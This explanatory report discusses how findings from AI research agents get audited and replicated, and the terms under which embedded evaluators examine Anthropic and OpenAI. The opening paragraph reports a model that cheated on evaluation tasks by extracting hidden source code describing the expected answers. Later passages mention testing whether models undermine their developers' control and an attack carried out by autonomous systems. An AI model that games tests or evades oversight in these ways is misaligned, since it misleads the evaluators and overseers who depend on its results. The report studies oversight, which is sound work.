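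Someone other than the operator should draw the sample, and only after the agent has committed to its results. Otherwise the operator could prepare the chosen findings more carefully than the rest. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the audit. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. It got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither figure robust.

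### Which findings to replicate first

A random audit measures average reliability, but errors do more damage in some findings than in others. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) gives no fixed rules for choosing what to replicate, because fields differ, but it describes what scientists can weigh. The case for replication is strongest when a false result could hurt many people, as with a vaccine meant for billions. Findings that will soon influence public policy also deserve priority, especially surprising ones. When two studies cost about the same and neither has urgent consequences, researchers should prefer the one that is expected to provide more information.

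The expected loss that a replication prevents is the probability that the finding is false, times the probability that the replication would expose a false finding, times the damage from acting on it. Suppose an agent reports that a new monitoring program catches dangerous behaviour by other AI systems. This claim is 90% likely to be true, but relying on it would cost $1 million if it were false. The agent also reports that planning improves mathematical reasoning, which is 50% likely to be true and would cost $50,000 if false. If a replication has a 95% chance of exposing either claim if it is false, replicating the first prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.95 × $1 million, or $95,000, and replicating the second prevents about $24,000. The monitoring claim should therefore be replicated first, even though it is more likely to be true. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrongly rejecting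 a true finding.

When an AI research agent gets a finding wrong, the damage includes everything it builds on that finding. Some of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed feed their results into the next round of work without human involvement, so one early mistake could spoil a long series of experiments. A finding that many later ones depend on is worth replicating before the agent continues, even if nobody outside the project will ever use it.

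Outsiders are sometimes more useful when they run a different experiment instead of repeating the same one. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that a theory usually makes several predictions, and that testing a new one often gives more information about the theory than repeating the first test. They also discuss an objection from the philosopher Feest, who argues that researchers often don't know which features of an experiment produce its effect. Her example is the "Mozart effect", in which people did better at spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. Later work found that the effect was much smaller than first reported and came from the lift in mood that upbeat music can bring. Something other than music could produce it too. A close replication could have succeeded without revealing any of this. A close replication of the planning experiment would likewise succeed without revealing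 that the answers' length produces the higher marks.

How much replication people want also depends on what they think a published finding is. Davis-Stober and colleagues contrast two attitudes, which they admit are close to caricature. People with a *Book of Truths* attitude expect published claims to be facts, so they want researchers to replicate heavily and correct whatever fails. People with a *Book of Conversations* attitude see papers as messages between specialists, who know that some claims are wrong. An AI agent may produce findings as rough ideas worth discussing, while the software that acts on them treats them as facts.

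One remedy is to label findings by how well outsiders have tested them. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a proposal by Lewandowsky and Oberauer for journals to publish new studies as "provisional". A study would become a permanent publication if it replicated, with the replicators as co-authors, and would be replaced by a record of the failure if it didn't. An operator could do the same with an agent's findings, and could prevent other systems from relying on provisional ones for anything important.

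### Who pays the checker

A checker from outside the company may still depend on it for money. In education, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues found larger effects in studies commissioned by developers, and some of those studies were done by outside evaluators whom the developer had paid. In medicine, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies did. The usual ratings of study quality did not account for the difference, so readers can't rule out a sponsor's influence just because a study's method looks sound.

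No similar comparison seems to exist for evaluators of AI systems, and the effect may not be the same size as in education or medicine. But its direction is a good reason to ask what evaluators receive from the companies whose systems they evaluate. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but Anthropic and several other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given it free use of their models, according to its website.

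Access may matter more than money, because an evaluator can't do its work without access. A company that can withdraw it therefore has influence even if it pays nothing. Gyges (2026) makes this argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and also argues that METR has too few staff and that they are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

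Other evaluators have commercial interests. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a reason to want the technology to seem safe. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

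### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Ordinary replication is often impossible for research on the largest AI models. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that such models cost more than $100 million to train, and hardly any outsider could train another one to test a company's claim. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations, examine the work from inside the companies.

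Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

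| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, offices and internal tools | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can redact but not block |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
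| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
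| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Sizov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article that METR's team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the team's six members to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. This comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

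OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms are narrower. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

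The limits on conversation may be the most serious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion with others who approach it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that such work has no standards yet.

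These conversations matter because an evaluator who reads only the files a company selects will miss what the company overlooked. An employee might mention a failed experiment that no one thought to include. But according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

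Evaluators' publication rights have improved since the summer. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported no interference, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less justified for a finding that the company's own tests are poor.

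Anthropic's terms have changed too. For the assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted heavily. Under the new arrangement, it can redact only categories decided in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The model design category could still cover much of what matters in AI research.

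The November assessment also shows what an outside reader can add. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR, working from figures in the private version, found that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions were accurate, but the company had picked the more reassuring one, and outsiders can't easily notice that kind of choice without seeing the figures.

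METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such disagreements count somewhat against the view that METR's ties to Anthropic keep it from criticizing the company. But they were fairly mild, and don't show what METR would do if a finding put its access at risk.

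The assessment was not a replication, because METR did not request or receive access to unreleased models and so could not test them itself. A mistake in the company's data would have passed into METR's analysis. The plans at OpenAI come closer to replication, because METR will run its own experiments on versions of the model and Transluce can use some of its own tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

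### How much outside checking is worth the cost?

Many researchers expect checking to limit scientific progress as agents improve. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind argues that agents have made hypotheses easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. The paper describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose two candidates, and Google's agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's did. The agent's choices were better, but the tests were still needed to show which of its three drugs didn't work.

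Google DeepMind wants governments to fund laboratories where scientists can test such ideas, as well as automated ones. It develops the agents, so it would benefit from public money spent on testing their suggestions, but its account of the bottleneck is still plausible. Automation suits only some fields, and cells take time to grow even in a robotic laboratory.

Advocates of more outside checking think current institutions will not cope. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that peer review relies on questioning researchers and punishing misconduct, which doesn't work with agents. It calls for research that others can observe by default, checking that grows with the volume of work, and clear records of who or what did each part. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful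 external testing* (2026) that checks must also start earlier. Its example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which happened well before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but testing the finished model can't prevent harm that has already happened.

The filtering example partly supports this side. Replicating the 573 findings that passed the self-check removes 191 false ones, or one for every three replications. That is worthwhile if acting on a false finding is worse than having to run three replications. But it also discards 37 true findings, and replicating the rejected findings too would achieve much less per replication.

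The opposing case is partly that checks take time and effort. Davis-Stober and colleagues warn that requiring every new publication to be fully reproducible could slow science, particularly for researchers with few resources. They cite Shiffrin and colleagues, who argue that science progresses best when many results fail to replicate, since a field that published only certainties would try too few new ideas. Others reply that false findings waste the effort of everyone who builds on them. That reply is stronger for agents, which can build on a false finding within hours.

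Confidentiality is a separate objection. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, though it may also be true. It is a better reason to limit publication than to limit checking. Transluce, for example, will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even though OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public version. A second evaluator with the same access could also test whether the first one's conclusions follow from the hidden evidence.

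The objection about cost is much weaker for computational research, where AI systems can already reproduce a paper for a few dollars, than for experiments with cells or patients. The need to wait for an outside check also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. An operator can start using a better prompt at once and drop it if an audit doesn't confirm the improvement. If the finding is that a monitoring program will catch a dangerous model, the operator may not be able to undo the harm from a mistake, so it is reasonable to hold up the work until an outsider has tested the program.
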